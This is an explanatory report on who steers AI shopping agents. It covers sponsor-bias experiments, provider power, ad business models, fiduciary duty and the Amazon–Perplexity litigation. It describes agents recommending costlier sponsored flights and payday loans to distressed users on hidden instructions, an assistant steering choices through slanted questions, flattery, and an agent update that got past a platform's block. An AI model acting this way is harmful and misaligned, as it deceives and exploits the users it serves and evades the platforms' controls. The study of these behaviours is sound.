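|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
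| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Act as my independent adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |

On GPT-4o, the user's one-sentence request for a table reduced sponsored recommendations to zero. Rewriting the site's own instructions was less effective, as even the most customer-friendly version only reduced them from 45% to 26%.

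The table probably explains only part of the effect, because the same sentence also includes an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that instruction worked nearly as well without a table. In this test, the sponsor seems to have gained most of its influence because the user didn't say how the agent should choose. A rule is easy to write when price is the deciding factor, but harder for choosing a good laptop or a reliable builder. Users also have to suspect a problem before they think of adding the sentence.

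The exact rates in these tests are less certain than they look, because another AI model classified the answers. The rate of sponsored recommendations in the same replies was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on which model classified them. The table's effect was much more consistent, as the rate with the table was at most 2% under all three models.

Harmful products were an exception. In another test, the models had standing instructions to promote payday lenders, which offer expensive short-term loans, and the user described being in financial distress. The ten open models promoted a payday loan or lender in 958 of 1,000 replies, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200. These figures slightly overstate the problem because the researchers counted replies containing certain keywords, which would include warnings against a lender. In Wu and colleagues' version of the test, GPT-5.1 recommended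 such loans 71% of the time. Maier and colleagues didn't test whether a user's request could prevent this. They argue that people in distress can't compare offers, so the model's safety training is their only protection.

### Why agents discount "Sponsored" labels but still favour sponsors

In ACES, a "Sponsored" tag made agents slightly less likely to choose a product. In the flight tests, agents often recommended a sponsored flight at twice the price. The sponsorship reached the agents in different ways, so these findings don't necessarily conflict.

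An agent can weigh a tag on a product page as information alongside the price and the rating, and it can reasonably be slightly suspicious of a paid placement. The company that runs the agent uses standing instructions to direct what it does. Maier and colleagues point out that current chat models give such instructions priority, which is why even a soft suggestion in them can outweigh a price difference of several hundred dollars.

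This explanation is partly an inference, since neither experiment varied both the tag and the instruction. Li cites more direct evidence from Wadi and Ma's *Whom Do AI Agents Work For?* (2026), which varied the party an agent worked for and reports that the agent's assigned role biased it towards sponsors.

Advertising on the page can still pay off, because a sponsor usually buys a better position along with the tag. For Claude Sonnet 4, moving to the top row multiplies a product's odds of being chosen by 3.4 and the tag multiplies them by 0.87, so together they nearly triple the odds. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two effects almost cancel out.

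### Influence through the agent's questions

An agent can also favour a sponsor through the questions it asks the user. In Li's simulation, a shopper chooses between two products that each have three features. One AI model asks her a single question, and a second model, which doesn't know who the sponsor is, recommends a product based on her answer.

Suppose headphones A sound better, headphones B are more comfortable, and both have the same battery life. If B is the sponsored product, the assistant can ask whether comfort or battery life matters more. A shopper who cares most about sound, then comfort, then battery life will truthfully answer "comfort" and get B, although A would suit her better. The assistant has told her nothing false, and the recommendation fits her answer.

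With a neutral question, the second model chose the sponsored product in 16 of 40 cases (40%). When Li instructed the assistant to ask about the sponsor's strength and leave out its rival's, the share rose to 70%. Another AI model reviewed 20 of those conversations and rated every recommendation consistent with the shopper's answer. A review that checks only whether a recommendation follows from the conversation could therefore miss this influence.

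The assistant didn't start steering choices through its questions unprompted. When Li told it only that the platform would benefit from sales of one product, its questions stayed fair and its recommendations didn't change. This was a small simulation with invented preferences, so it shows that an assistant can steer choices through its questions, but not that any company's assistant does.

### What consumer assistants recommend

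Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, tested AI services that people actually use. In September 2026 they put 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews (the generated answers above some search results), and asked each question three times. ChatGPT stated a preference in the first person in 79% of the answers that named a product, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews.

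ChatGPT sounded confident, but its recommendations varied when it was asked the same question twice. On average, about 18% of all the products named in two ChatGPT answers appeared in both, compared with 29% for Gemini and 42% for AI Overviews. These figures are somewhat too low because the count treats "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. A shopper who asks once sees one of several possible answers and can't tell whether a product was left out by chance or by design. If a provider slightly favoured one brand, it would be hard to detect without repeating the same request many times.

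ChatGPT and Gemini also displayed mostly different websites for the same question. On average, they had only 5.4% of websites in common, and in 77% of comparisons they had none. Each provider therefore has considerable influence over which reviewers and shops a buyer sees. The audit doesn't show why the lists differ, and it isn't evidence that advertisers paid for any recommendation.

Most experiments reach a model through its API, the connection that software developers use, while shoppers use the website or app. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent identical questions to both within a fraction of a second, the ChatGPT website and API shared only 12% of their displayed websites on average. Results from an API may therefore not describe what a shopper sees. Outside researchers may soon learn more, because on August 31, 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online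 search engine, which subjects OpenAI to independent audits and requires it to give researchers access to data.

### What mock shops can't show

We can't tell from ACES whether agents give shops more power than they already had, because Allouah and colleagues didn't run the same test on human shoppers, who might be easier or harder to steer. People also favour products at the top of a page and respond to a shop's endorsements. Allouah and colleagues note that the models were roughly as sensitive to price as people are estimated to be.

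The user in the mock shop also had almost no influence, because the request didn't include any of her preferences. A mother who specifies the screen size, the software and an $800 limit leaves the shop and the model less influence over the choice. The agents also saw no product pages, so they couldn't discover when a rewritten description was misleading. The main experiment had no correct product, so the results show that an agent's choice changed but not whether the buyer was worse off.

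A test with a single agent can't show what happens once everyone adapts. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* is an attempt to study this by simulating a market in which many agents search and trade at the same time. Buecheler and colleagues describe earlier research in which sellers wrote web pages that made real search assistants promote the sellers' products and discredit competing ones. Each seller had a reason to do this, but as more sellers did it, the assistants recommended all the products less often.

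### Who can steer what

The experiments suggest that at least five parties can influence an agent's choice, each by a different route.

| Party | What it can change | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| User | The criteria in her request | She can't easily correct a bias she doesn't know about |
| Agent provider | Standing instructions, the questions the agent asks, how long it reasons | Models react differently, and a precise request can overrule a soft instruction |
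| Model developer | Training and updates | Effects on particular products are hard to predict |
| Host platform | Which products appear, their order, the shop's endorsements | The best position varies from one model to another |
| Seller | Price and product description | Most rewritten descriptions made no clear difference |

A seller can also buy some of the other parties' influence. It can pay the shop for a better position, usually with a visible label, or pay the agent provider, which may get it an instruction that the user never sees. A legal duty of loyalty to the user would have to address this second arrangement in particular.

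The order in which these parties act also matters. *AI-Mediation in Retail Markets* (2026) describes a retailer that decides which products the AI system can see, while the system decides which of those the customer sees. The user's criteria can only apply to the products that remain. Maier and colleagues' request for a table succeeded because the agent could already see the cheaper flight. If the booking site had removed that flight, the same request would have produced a neutral table that listed only expensive flights.

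A user who wants more control can tell her agent more about herself, but this may also help the sellers it deals with. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, argue that sellers gain information from the descriptions people give their agents. A mother who explains why her son needs a laptop by Monday may get a better match but also reveal how much she would pay for it.

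## Does the company that runs the agent hold the power?

Anything the mother tells her agent so that it can get her a better laptop also reaches the agent provider. The provider can also change the agent's instructions or model overnight. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the first successful agents will by default be platform agents, which would give providers a great deal of power over users and a reason to use that power for their own benefit.

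### Whom an intermediary serves

Kapoor and colleagues begin with intermediaries in general, meaning people or companies that stand between two or more others. They classify intermediaries in three ways, each a matter of degree.

| | One end of the scale | The other end |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it acts for | A representative acts for one party, as a lawyer does | A go-between moves back and forth between the parties, as a matchmaker does |
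| Whose interests it advances | Those of the party it acts for | Its own, or a third party's |
| How far it shapes the relationship | A neutral pipeline passes on whatever it receives | A "constitutive" intermediary determines what the parties can do |

Today's large platforms are near the right-hand end of all three scales. eBay, for instance, detects and prohibits users' attempts to swap contact details, which makes it harder for buyers and sellers to deal with each other elsewhere. A platform agent would resemble these platforms, while an agent advocate, which its user controls, would represent only that user's interests.

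Even an agent advocate, which the user controls, would heavily shape the relationship because it would shortlist her options. Her control changes whom this influence serves but doesn't remove it.

Kapoor and colleagues give several reasons to expect platform agents. Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft already have the users and records of how those users work, which help train agents. They have spent billions on AI and want a return. They can also buy promising rivals or undercut them. Competition won't necessarily prevent this, because a newcomer able to unseat one of these companies has a strong incentive to take its place and keep its business model. Kapoor and colleagues name OpenAI and xAI as newcomers that hope to become platforms.

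### Four sources of a provider's power

Companies already track people across the internet, but they mostly use the data in bulk, with little effect on any one person. An agent can learn about someone from her mail, diary and years of conversation. *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents* (2026) points out that this gives the agent a fuller profile of her than any single platform has. Kapoor and colleagues fear that a company that knows people as well as their close friends do could manipulate them individually for profit. In the flight-booking tests, models already recommended the expensive sponsored flight more often to users who seemed well off.

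A provider can also influence what its users buy. People now sometimes avoid the deal a platform prefers by doing their own research, or by arranging a second stay directly with an Airbnb host. Once an agent handles these purchases, they will have fewer chances to check, and the provider could favour its own products or those of companies that share revenue with it. *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* (2026) adds that small biases accumulate over a long task, even when each step seems to help the user. Suppose an agent makes five independent decisions when buying a laptop, such as which shops to search and which warranty to add, and each has a 10% chance of favouring the provider at the user's expense. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

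An agent also becomes harder to leave as it gathers information about its user. After several years, the mother's agent may have information about which brands she distrusts and how her son treats his belongings, though she never wrote any of this down. A rival without this information would serve her worse, even if its software were better. A provider can make leaving even harder by designing its other services to work best with its own agent.

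Control of attention is the third source of power. People who read news on social media still get it from several platforms and see some variety. If an agent browses for them, its provider influences what they read and how the agent presents it. Kapoor and colleagues expect that agents could also change what people want, for example by expressing approval or disapproval of their tastes.

Finally, a provider can govern its users through guardrails, which are limits on what an agent will do. Like copyright software that blocks a copy, an agent can decline to act, so the provider doesn't have to catch anyone breaking its rules. Skilled users often get round guardrails, but Kapoor and colleagues think guardrails constrain most ordinary people well enough for a company to impose its rules, whether or not those rules are legitimate. If a provider's agent refused to deal with second-hand sellers,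 for example, people who bought everything through the agent could no longer buy second-hand goods, though it would only slightly inconvenience those who still shopped for themselves.

Some guardrails are meant to protect people who can't protect themselves, such as the distressed borrowers in the payday-loan tests. The complaint about guardrails is therefore strongest when a company makes a rule for its own convenience and users can't contest it.

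### What agent advocates would need

An agent advocate would run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud, so she could see and control what it does with her data. It could read a social network and show her the posts without the tracking, combine several messaging services in one group chat, or decide whether an article is worth a few cents. Kapoor and colleagues also hope such agents would do the tedious work of organising users who want to resist a platform together.

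Kapoor and colleagues name three conditions for this. One is broad public access to computing power and to capable models that platform companies don't own. A small company could build an agent advocate on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, but the supplier might later change its strategy. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are safer from such changes. But many of the best come from companies such as Meta, Google and Alibaba, which run platforms themselves and may use their licences to forbid agents that take revenue from them. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want democracies to fund public models and affordable computing power. In 2025 they thought that agent advocates running entirely on a user's device would be infeasible for some time. A year later, *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent* argued that this had become a practical engineering task.

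Open standards are another condition. Each agent would carry credentials that describe its abilities and identify a person or company responsible for it. Shared protocols would let agents from different makers communicate, and clearinghouses would check their transactions for fraud and collusion, much as payment networks check card payments.

The remaining condition is market regulation. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that regulators prevent platforms from blocking agents that use their ordinary pages, and perhaps require platforms to offer authorised agents a direct software connection. They also want users to be able to take their data when they change provider.

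### How Kapoor and colleagues answer their critics

Kapoor and colleagues consider why platform agents might not become a problem. Agents may stay too unreliable or expensive, websites may block them, or people may prefer a platform's agent because it is convenient and secure. They reply that even some of the risks they describe would justify moving towards agent advocates. This is a reasonable response to doubts about reliability, which have weakened since 2025 but not disappeared. It is less convincing on convenience, because if most people knowingly choose a platform's agent, better alternatives will not by themselves reduce its provider's power.

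Critics may also say that agent advocates are infeasible because nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an agent is loyal, earlier attempts to decentralise the internet mostly failed, and a company that starts by serving users may change course when it needs money. Kapoor and colleagues concede that these are serious obstacles and point to their three conditions. They add that agents have an advantage over earlier alternatives to platforms, because one person can benefit from an agent that works across existing services, while a new messaging app is useless until the user's friends join. This advantage is a better answer to the objection about past failures than to the one about money, because the maker of an agent advocate still needs revenue.

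Agent advocates also wouldn't prevent fraud, collusion between agents or job losses. Kapoor and colleagues accept this and say they are addressing only the harms of platform agents. They call agent advocates with suitable safety rules a "pareto improvement", meaning that some people gain and nobody loses. This goes too far, because platforms would lose revenue, and so might the free services that advertising funds.

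They also see other remedies, including privacy law, antitrust enforcement and a ban on platforms controlling agents in sensitive areas such as banking and healthcare. They doubt that the United States will adopt most of these measures.

### Can users restrain a provider by leaving?

A provider has less power over people who can easily switch to another. By 2026 users had several good assistants to choose from, but estimates of market concentration differ widely.

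| What was measured | ChatGPT | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Share of users, end of May 2026 | 46.4% | Gemini 27.7%, Claude 10.3% |
| Share of website and app sessions, September 2026 | Over 81% | No rival reached 10% |

Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) reports the user figures, which come from the data company Sensor Tower. Sensor Tower (2026) counts unique users across apps and the web, so someone who opens an assistant once a month counts as much as someone who uses it all day. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports the session figures, which the firm Graphite estimated for six chatbots.

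Tech Newsday reports 1.1 billion monthly users for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude. Dividing Graphite's September sessions by these May figures gives about 55 sessions a month for each ChatGPT user and at most 16 for each user of Gemini or Claude. This is a rough calculation because it combines figures from different months and different data companies, and Graphite's count may miss people who use Gemini inside other Google products. But it suggests that many people have a second assistant and seldom use it. Having a second assistant makes it easier to leave the first, but most of the day-to-day influence stays with one company.

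Users sometimes leave a company in large numbers. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) reports that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose to about 200% above their average in the week of March 9, after OpenAI made an agreement with the Department of War. Many of these users appear to have switched to Claude, whose maker, Anthropic, had declined a partnership with the Pentagon. Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT from March 1 to 5, and its US share rose from 4.4% to nearly 14% in the year to May.

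This shows that users can punish a provider for something they read about in the news. It is weaker evidence that they would punish a biased ranking, which they may never notice.

Moving an assistant's memory has also become easier. Google's *Make the switch* (2026) describes a tool that gives users a prompt to paste into their old assistant. The assistant summarises what it has stored about them, and they paste the summary into Gemini. They can also upload their full chat history, though Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* says that downloading it may take up to a day. Anthropic has a similar tool for importing memories, which Tom's Guide's *You can move your ChatGPT memory to Claude in 60 seconds* found quick and simple.

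These tools weaken the argument about lock-in, at least for assistants that mostly talk. They transfer conversations and facts that an assistant can put into words, but not everything an agent uses. With the user's permission, Gemini draws on Gmail, Photos and Search history, which a rival can't get by importing chats. Someone who switches agents would probably also have to reconnect accounts, set spending limits again and find out which mistakes the new agent makes. Switching therefore seems likely to get harder as people use assistants to act as well as to advise.

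Open-weight models let users leave a provider more fully, because the provider can't alter a copy that runs on someone else's computer. Kapoor and colleagues assume that few people will build their own agents and that small companies will build agents for them. Most users would then still depend on a company, but they could use the same model elsewhere.

### How providers earn money in 2026

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, for adults on its free tier and its $8-a-month Go plan. By the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), tens of thousands of advertisers were using the ad service and annualized ad revenue was $1 billion. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that the rate was $2 billion before the holiday season and reached $3 billion after Cyber Monday. An annualized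 rate scales recent sales up to a full year, so holiday sales may have inflated the $3 billion figure. OpenAI also sells subscriptions, business products and access to its models.

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) promises that advertisements won't influence answers, that the company won't sell users' data to advertisers or optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, and that it will always offer a way to avoid advertisements. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company matches advertisements to the topic of a conversation, past chats and earlier reactions to advertisements. It labels them and shows them apart from the answer. Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of clicks.

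If OpenAI keeps these promises, it isn't putting sponsors' interests into the model's instructions, as the researchers did in the flight tests. But it does use what people tell their assistant to choose which ads to show them, which is part of what Kapoor and colleagues predicted. Users can turn personalisation off.

Anthropic has chosen not to carry advertisements and earns its money from subscriptions and business contracts. Its *Claude is a space to think* gives the example of a user who mentions sleeping badly. An assistant without advertising would look for the cause, while one with advertising would also have a reason to look for a chance to sell something. Anthropic argues that even advertisements shown separately from the assistant's answers encourage a company to maximise how long and how often people use its product, though the most useful conversation may be short.

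This is a competitor's argument, and Anthropic allows itself to change the policy if it explains why. Anthropic also claims that Claude's only incentive is to give a helpful answer. But a company that sells subscriptions earns more when customers stay, and one that charges by usage earns more when an agent does more work. Either can happen because the agent is helpful or because customers have come to depend on it.

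Commissions would create a more direct conflict. When OpenAI introduced a checkout inside ChatGPT in 2025, The Decoder expected the company to take a cut of purchases (*OpenAI launches online shopping payment function for ChatGPT*). OpenAI shelved this checkout in 2026 and takes no cut from its new Wallet at launch, according to Wagman (2026) in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* She describes nothing that would stop OpenAI from taking a cut later.

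### What a duty of loyalty would forbid

Wagman wants enforceable standards for whose interests an agent serves, like those for financial brokers and advisers. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) notes that fiduciary duty, which obliges people such as trustees to act in someone else's interests, doesn't currently apply to conversational AI. An assistant that favoured an advertiser without telling its user would not breach that duty.

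*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) argues that providers should nevertheless regard themselves as bound by a fiduciary duty. An assistant built to advise or support people presents itself as acting for them and invites them to rely on it. In fiduciary law, such an undertaking can bind a company even if its terms of service deny it. Lange thinks a general-purpose assistant meets the test once someone has used it for months and trusted it with personal information. The case is weaker for a tool used for a single session, so the booking site's agent in the flight tests might fall outside his account. If different companies train the model and run the agent, each owes the duty for the part it controls.

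On this account, a loyal provider may make a profit but may not let its commercial interests shape an assistant at the user's expense. Lange distinguishes three kinds of measures a company might use to train and improve its product. Signals that track whether users benefit create no conflict. Satisfaction scores are an imperfect guide to people's interests, and relying on them becomes disloyal if a company knows they mislead but keeps using them because correcting them would reduce engagement. Measures of retention or revenue create a conflict from the start.

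A provider with such a conflict is in breach even if no user is worse off. Lange compares the provider to a trustee who invests a trust's money in a business from which she personally profits. The trustee has done wrong even if the investment succeeds, because the beneficiary was entitled to a decision in which she had no personal stake. Similarly, suppose a laptop maker pays the mother's provider to favour its model, which also happens to be the best one for her son. The mother gets the right laptop, but she had no reason to trust how it was chosen. Under this rule, she also wouldn't have to prove which laptop a loyal agent would have chosen.

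Lange sets out what a provider must do about a conflict:

- If it can eliminate the conflict, it must, for example by refusing commissions.
- If it can't, it must neutralise the conflict so that it doesn't affect decisions about users.
- If it can do neither, it must stop the activity.

AI companies may find it especially hard to neutralise a conflict of interest. A financial adviser's commission is separate from her advice, but an AI company may train its model on the engagement figures that cause the conflict. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* also allows a provider to deal with a conflict by disclosing it adequately. Disclosure may not be enough, however, because "Sponsored" labels barely reduced the chatbots' influence in the e-book experiment.

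### How anyone could check

Testing an agent's recommendations can reveal bias, but it can't rule out a conflict of interest, because a provider with a conflict may still give good advice. Wagman points out that a signed record of what the user authorised can't prove that the agent was free of outside incentives either.

Lange would have companies separate the teams responsible for engagement from those that design how the assistant treats users. Companies would also record their reasons for each important decision, name the people responsible and let independent reviewers examine how they train and evaluate their models. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes a protocol for outside auditors that could help with this. The auditors would identify who deploys, pays for, hosts and can instruct an agent, and check this against contracts, payment records and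 declarations of interest. They would also record which model the agent used and which rules applied while it ran. A named person with authority to withhold approval would sign the result.

An auditor with this evidence could find a laptop maker's payment in the accounts and then look for a matching instruction in the agent's configuration. A preference the model acquired in training would be harder to find, so auditors would still need repeated tests like those in the mock shop.

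Critics of earlier proposals to treat digital platforms as fiduciaries argued that the conflict of interest is built into the business, that nobody could enforce the duty across so many users, and that the label might displace stronger measures. Lange responds by limiting his account to long-term assistants and presenting it as an addition to regulation and competition policy. He also admits that companies could claim to comply without removing the conflict.

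An agent's loyalty to its user can also conflict with other people's interests. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) suggests training agents to be loyal to their users except where an action would break the law, and says that holding agents to a developer's own definition of harmlessness might breach that loyalty. An agent trained this way might bargain ruthlessly with a small seller as long as it stayed within the law. Agent advocates pose the same problem because they too serve only their users.

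### What would remain without advertising

Providers would keep much of their power even if they all gave up advertisements and commissions. Doing so would remove the most obvious motive for steering purchases, although a provider that owns a shop could still favour that shop.

| Source of power | Without advertisements or commissions |
|---|---|
| Steering towards sponsors | Mostly disappears |
| Knowledge of the user | Remains, with fewer reasons to exploit it |
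| Lock-in | Remains, since subscriptions also depend on keeping customers |
| Flattery | Remains wherever human ratings reward it |
| Guardrails | Remain |
| Changes to the agent without the user's consent | Remain wherever a company hosts the agent |

Lange points out that models learn to agree with people because human raters reward agreement during training, so flattery can appear under any business model. A company that earns money from engagement has an additional reason not to correct it.

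A provider can also misuse its power while acting against its own commercial interest. Lange imagines a company that makes its assistant challenge users more often because it believes this is good for them. The company announces and explains the change, and expects people to use the assistant less as a result. It isn't disloyal, but it has overruled users who had set up the assistant to work in a certain way. Lange regards this as a breach of good faith, the duty to use authority only for purposes the relationship allows. He would permit changes that the law requires or that prevent abuse, if that is the company's real reason for making them.

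The argument about platform agents is therefore stronger on what providers can do than on what they will do, which depends more on their business model. Providers can observe, restrict and revise an agent because they host it. A user can escape much of this power by running an open-weight model herself, as long as the shops she wants to buy from allow her agent.

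## Can websites and services shut a user's agent out?

A user who runs her own agent still depends on the host platform. She can log in to her Amazon account and buy a laptop by hand, but Amazon doesn't allow an outside agent to do it for her. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser, over agent purchases like this. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) calls the resulting decision the first by a federal appeals court on how US anti-hacking law applies to AI agents.

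### How Amazon and Perplexity came to court

The dispute began with an earlier Perplexity product, "Buy with Pro". Retail Insight Network, summarising Amazon's complaint, reports that in November 2024 this tool placed orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Comet works in the customer's own account instead. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products could not use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to give Comet's agent, the Assistant, a distinctive user-agent string, the line of text a browser sends to identify itself, so Amazon couldn't easily tell the agent from a human customer.

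Amazon's complaint, as reported by PPC Land, alleges that Amazon put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, and that Perplexity released an update that got past it within 24 hours. It also alleges that Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, twice in September and sent a letter on October 31 demanding that Perplexity stop. Amazon sued a few days later. Perplexity replied publicly that easier shopping means more sales, but that Amazon was "more interested in serving you ads" (Insurance Journal, 2025).

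The case turned on how the Assistant works:

1. The customer asks it to do something on Amazon, such as find a laptop.
2. It takes a screenshot of the page in her browser and sends this to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers analyse the screenshot and send back an instruction about where to go next.
4. The browser on her computer follows the instruction and contacts Amazon.

On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's servers directly.

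### Why the appeals court said that the user "accesses" Amazon

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal law that forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, and on a similar California law. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that kept Comet's agent off Amazon while the case continued. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision against a company that had sent messages through Facebook (Jones Day, 2026). Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) concludes that an agent may break the law by entering a user's account after the website has banned the agent, even if the user gave permission. On this view, Amazon could overrule the mother's decision to let an agent use her account.

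The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, suspended the order about a week later, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and set it aside on August 4. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) reports that in the appeal, Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser feature that fills in a customer's address, and Amazon replied that Perplexity's servers sent the Assistant instructions for navigating the shop, so the Assistant's actions were Perplexity's.

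The judges started with the words of the statute, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer. "Whoever" means a person or a company, and the Assistant, "however advanced", is a tool, so the question was whether the customer or Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers. To access a computer is to enter it, and it was the customer's browser that communicated with Amazon. The court concluded that the customer had accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help and that Perplexity had not.

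The judges also addressed *Power Ventures*, noting that the earlier court had focused on authorisation and had assumed that the company accessed Facebook. They found a closer match in a case about BrandTotal, whose browser extension collected data that Facebook had already sent to people's computers. The Assistant does more than that extension did, but neither company's servers contacted the website directly.

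The court was also cautious because the CFAA is a criminal law as well as a basis for lawsuits, and judges read unclear criminal laws narrowly. If using an agent against Amazon's wishes counted as hacking, customers who used one might be committing a crime. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reports that the court also thought the injunction "would impair consumer choice".

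The digital rights group EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, called the result legally and technically correct. The result fits the wording of the statute but leaves largely open who controls the agent. Perplexity's servers determine the steps, so the company has considerable authority over what happens in the account, although the law treats the customer as the one who enters it. In comments on McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman compares the case with older disputes about who performs an act online. In one, a court held that customers of a remote video recorder made the copies because they pressed the button. In another, Ticketmaster won against a company whose software helped brokers buy up scarce tickets. Goldman expects courts to look closely at what each provider does to help its users, and to hold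 it responsible beyond some point that no one has yet defined.

### What the ruling left to Amazon

The court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claims on the evidence so far, and wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." It didn't decide whether Perplexity had authorisation, whether Amazon had suffered the $5,000 loss that the CFAA requires, or whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws. It also left open whether a developer with more control over its agent could itself count as accessing a website.

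An agent with a different design might therefore lose. Ropes & Gray warn that the result may differ for agents that contact a website's servers without going through the user's device. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Meta's Muse runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, so it may contact the shop without going through the mother's computer. For the mother, the two designs could produce the same purchase. Comet's design also leaves the privacy question open, because screenshots of her account still go to Perplexity.

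The ruling also leaves Amazon's terms of service enforceable, and an earlier case suggests how much this can matter. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that hiQ, a company that collected public profiles from LinkedIn, had not accessed them "without authorization" under the CFAA. But as Ropes & Gray note, a lower court later found that hiQ had broken its agreement with LinkedIn, and the case ended with a permanent injunction against hiQ and $500,000 in damages. The comparison isn't exact, because hiQ had used fake profiles, which Comet's customers don't do.

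Contract law may expose users more than Perplexity, because it was users who accepted Amazon's terms. Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue them, perhaps even under the CFAA. A CFAA claim seems weak against someone who only looks at her own account, since the Supreme Court held in 2021 that people who are allowed to access information don't violate the CFAA by using it for a forbidden purpose. A breach of contract claim would be easier to make. Suing customers would be bad for business, but Amazon might not need to sue if it could threaten to close their accounts.

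Finally, the ruling didn't order Amazon to serve agents. Amazon may still detect and block them if it can.

### What happened after the ruling

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling and called Comet "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on September 10.

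Ten days later Amazon began blocking Muse. According to Bishop's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (2026), Amazon had first asked Meta to remove the store from Muse altogether, but Meta declined. People who sent Muse to Amazon now saw a message that an unauthorised AI agent violated the conditions of use "to which our customers have agreed". On September 21 Amazon also filed a new version of its complaint against Perplexity. According to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), Amazon alleges that Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with its own servers' activity. This could matter a great deal, because the court's decision depended on that activity. Constantin notes that Amazon was now relying on contract law in both disputes.

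Blocking works best against agents that identify themselves. Modern Retail (2025) found that Amazon had set a rule against "ChatGPT-User", the name of the software that fetches live information for ChatGPT. An agent that looks like an ordinary browser is harder to catch. As long as platforms use identification to exclude agents, providers have a reason to hide them, and hiding them gives platforms more reason to be suspicious.

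An agent can spread even if one shop refuses it, as Muse's rapid growth that autumn showed. But Muse users still have to buy things from Amazon themselves.

### What a delegation right would protect

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, argue that these disputes concern something narrower than access to a platform. The mother already has the right to search, compare and buy in her account. What nobody has settled is whether she must do these things herself. They define a delegation right as an account holder's right to have an automated proxy use the account for her, subject to four limits:

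- It is revocable, so she can end the agent's access at any time.
- It preserves her identity, because the agent acts as her representative and the account remains hers.
- Its scope is limited to what she may already do and what she has authorised.
- It covers only the mode of use, meaning whether she acts by hand or through software.

"Buy with Pro" would probably fail the second test, since Perplexity used its own accounts. The right also wouldn't cover an agent that bypassed a security check or collected other people's data. A delegation right differs from a right to data portability, which lets people move their data elsewhere. A platform could hand over every record of the mother's purchases and still forbid her agent to buy anything.

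Zhang and Xu treat permission to use an agent as a form of residual control, the right to decide whatever a contract or rule has left open. No contract can cover every future change to agents, websites and security threats, so somebody has to decide new cases as they arise. At present the platform usually decides, and it also writes and revises the terms.

### How the right to refuse changes the bargain

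In Zhang and Xu's model, a user, an agent provider and a platform each invest in making the agent useful. The user sets out her preferences, the provider adapts the agent to the site, and the platform maintains its systems. They then bargain over the value they have created together. By this point they can't recover their investments, so a platform that can still block the agent is in a strong position.

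The model divides the gains by the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. Each party's share is the value it adds when it joins, averaged over every possible order in which the parties could join one at a time.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose the three together create a surplus of 100, and no one or two of them can create anything alone. With three parties there are six possible orders. The platform adds value only when it joins last:

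| Order of joining | Platform adds, if it can block the agent | Platform adds, if user and provider can earn 60 without its consent |
|---|---|---|
| Platform, user, provider | 0 | 0 |
| Platform, provider, user | 0 | 0 |
| User, platform, provider | 0 | 0 |
| Provider, platform, user | 0 | 0 |
| User, provider, platform | 100 | 40 |
| Provider, user, platform | 100 | 40 |
| Average | 33.3 | 13.3 |

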